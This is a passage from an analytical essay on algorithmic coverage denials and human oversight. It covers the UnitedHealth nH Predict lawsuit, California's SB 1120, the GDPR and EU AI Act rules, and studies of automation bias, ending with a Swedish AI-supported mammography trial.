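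The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Medicare Advantage patients appeal much more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers requests for approval before treatment. The health department's inspector general studied requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Multiplying the share of denials that patients appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed:

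| Source | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| KFF, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| HHS OIG, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. In the inspector general's data, the share of all denials that were mistakes could range from about 17%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 99%, if every one was wrong. The true share is probably well inside that range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some are too ill or confused to try.

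Some of UnitedHealth's reversals may be legal tactics rather than admissions of error. The plaintiffs themselves allege that the company usually gives up when a case reaches an administrative judge, so that no patient gets to the last stage of appeal. Independent reviewers also upheld several of the denials in the lawsuit, including one for Glennette Kell, who had won an earlier appeal but found that the company had already issued a new denial.

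The inspector general's figures are bad for UnitedHealth, but they cover admissions, and the company says its staff stopped using nH Predict to review admissions in May 2023. In a letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for nursing facilities. They also wrote that the company denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, where it says it doesn't use nH Predict, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. MedCity News (2026) reports that insurers as a group overturned 43% of the inpatient rehabilitation denials that patients appealed. So an insurer can refuse a great deal of care without nH Predict, and banning the program would not necessarily change that.

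### The company's reply

UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesman quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) called it a guide to the help a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process in more detail:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for the next review.
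2. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records. She may approve a longer stay but may not refuse one. If she is unsure, she refers the case to a medical director.
3. The medical director, a licensed physician, applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict.

UnitedHealth Group also denies the 90% figure in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), saying the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

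Even on this account, the program can affect who loses coverage, because it helps determine when someone reviews the stay. Suppose a physician makes every decision, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending payment. The risk of wrongly losing payment is then 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% for a patient who has two reviews and 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% for one who has six. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

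The lawsuit now depends on a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but let the two contract claims continue. The court's *Order* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents about the program's goals, use and oversight, and about whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company may keep the source code secret. This is a reasonable compromise, since the code would show how the program calculates an estimate but not what a coordinator risks by ignoring it.

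The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict in effect decides coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken lost his coverage.

### American rules that reserve denials to clinicians

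In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could not end payment based on a predicted length of stay alone. California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups.

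SB 1120 would prohibit an insurer from automatically stopping payment on the predicted day. But UnitedHealth's process, as the company describes it, seems to comply, and the law sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. The law also probably doesn't protect most people in Lokken's position, even in California, because the federal provision that defeated most of the plaintiffs' claims overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage.

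The time a review takes can matter more than who signs it. Cigna, another large insurer, is contesting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). If so, a licensed physician made each decision without reading any of the records.

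The federal government is itself testing AI in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval in advance. Its WISeR programme (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The programme excludes emergency care, which limits the danger of a wrong refusal. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so the clinician works for a firm that gains from refusals. The subcommittee had found a similar problem at the big insurers. They all insisted that humans made the final denials, but their employees may have felt pressure to follow the software.

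### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

A more general European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

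The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation might escape it by having an employee confirm each result. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule would not protect borrowers, because the score would count only as preparation for a decision made by the bank's employee.

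For a system like nH Predict, applying this test would mean asking how heavily the reviewers relied on the estimate, not just whether a physician signed the decision. That is a better question, but it is hard to answer from records alone. If reviewers agree with a score 98 times out of 100, they may be copying it, or the score may be very good. Distinguishing the two requires observing what reviewers do when the score is wrong.

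Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that people can notice such errors. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard it and stop the system. Under the article, the overseer should also stay aware of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and ambulance dispatch, so the invented county's program would probably qualify. The Act exempts military systems.

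Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe the delay as part of a regulatory retreat in which the EU also withdrew a planned directive on AI liability.

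### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person who is allowed to correct a machine will be able to. Ben Green examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from several countries. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions. Others stressed, as the Wisconsin court did with sentencing scores, that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, or required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

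Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell which they have received. He argued that oversight rules can therefore do harm as well as fail to help. A government agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm because a person will check it, and if the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the algorithm's makers can blame the person who was supposed to check. A military can likewise justify a targeting program because officers approve its targets, even if they take only 20 seconds, and can blame those officers for its mistakes.

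Green's alternative would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to give evidence that people can supervise it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence. Moor similarly demands that people show a machine's competence before giving it power, but Green also wants evidence about the human supervisor.

But people sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and they sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to disagree. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's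 records, so they had evidence of their own. Green's criticism is stronger where the algorithm's output is nearly all the person sees.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments can answer the question that the SCHUFA test raises, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

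| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare the radiologists' results with good and bad advice, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have done without advice.

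Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped. But the result casts doubt on the hope behind Article 14 that making overseers aware of automation bias will protect them from it.

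In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave compared people who had access to an AI assistant with people who worked alone, though on reasoning puzzles with no lives at stake. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong answers by the assistant but did not eliminate it.

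An aid can help on average even if its users are poor at supervising it. With a gain of 25 points when the aid is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, it does harm overall only if it is wrong more than 25 ÷ (25 + 15) = 62.5% of the time. An insurer or hospital could truthfully report better results with such an aid, even though a patient whose case it got wrong would be worse off than with an unaided doctor. A law that relies on a human to protect that patient works only if the human catches the aid's mistakes, which people do poorly.

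Long use of an aid may also weaken the skill that supervision requires. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% a few months afterwards. The patients were not randomly assigned, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Excessive trust isn't universal, since the Kenyan clinicians ignored most of a model's correct alerts, but they were no better than the radiologists at judging when to trust the AI.

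### Who gets the blame

A rule that makes people responsible for correcting a machine can be unfair if they often cannot do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator nearest to an automated system similarly takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

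The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits this description in part. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene. The driver was watching a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely required her to act, and psychologists had known for decades that people do that job badly.

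Medical directors who sign denials could be in the same position if a court finds that they had too little time or freedom to disagree. Patients may not even be able to find out who made the decision. Kell says that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Radiologists did badly when given misleading suggestions, but they have done well with a real system. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with AI-supported screening. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back.

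The AI-supported group's screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% in the standard group, with almost no difference in false alarms. Earlier results had shown that it cut the number of readings by 44%. The percentages count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between that screening and the next, normally within about two years:

- With AI: 338 found at screening, 82 later. 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
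- Without AI: 262 found at screening, 93 later. 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. The number found later fell by only 11, and the rate by about 12%, which could be chance. Since the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Some of the additional ones were therefore probably growing too slowly to appear within two years, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that the new method is at least as safe and takes far less work, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

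Several features probably made the combination work, though the trial tested them only together. The radiologists had a narrow task, to decide whether an image justified further tests, and they could see the image. They did not have to overrule the software in a few seconds, and they could spend the time it saved on ordinary images examining suspicious ones. The software could reduce the number of radiologists reading a mammogram from two to one, but at least one always read it. Most importantly, the researchers followed the women for long enough to count the cancers that the screening had missed.

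Insurers usually don't count their wrong denials this way. A patient who goes home too early and falls appears in the record of nursing days as a short stay. An insurer could track falls, readmissions and deaths after each denial, and have independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of these denials that were wrong to within about five percentage points, and reveal far more than appeals have.
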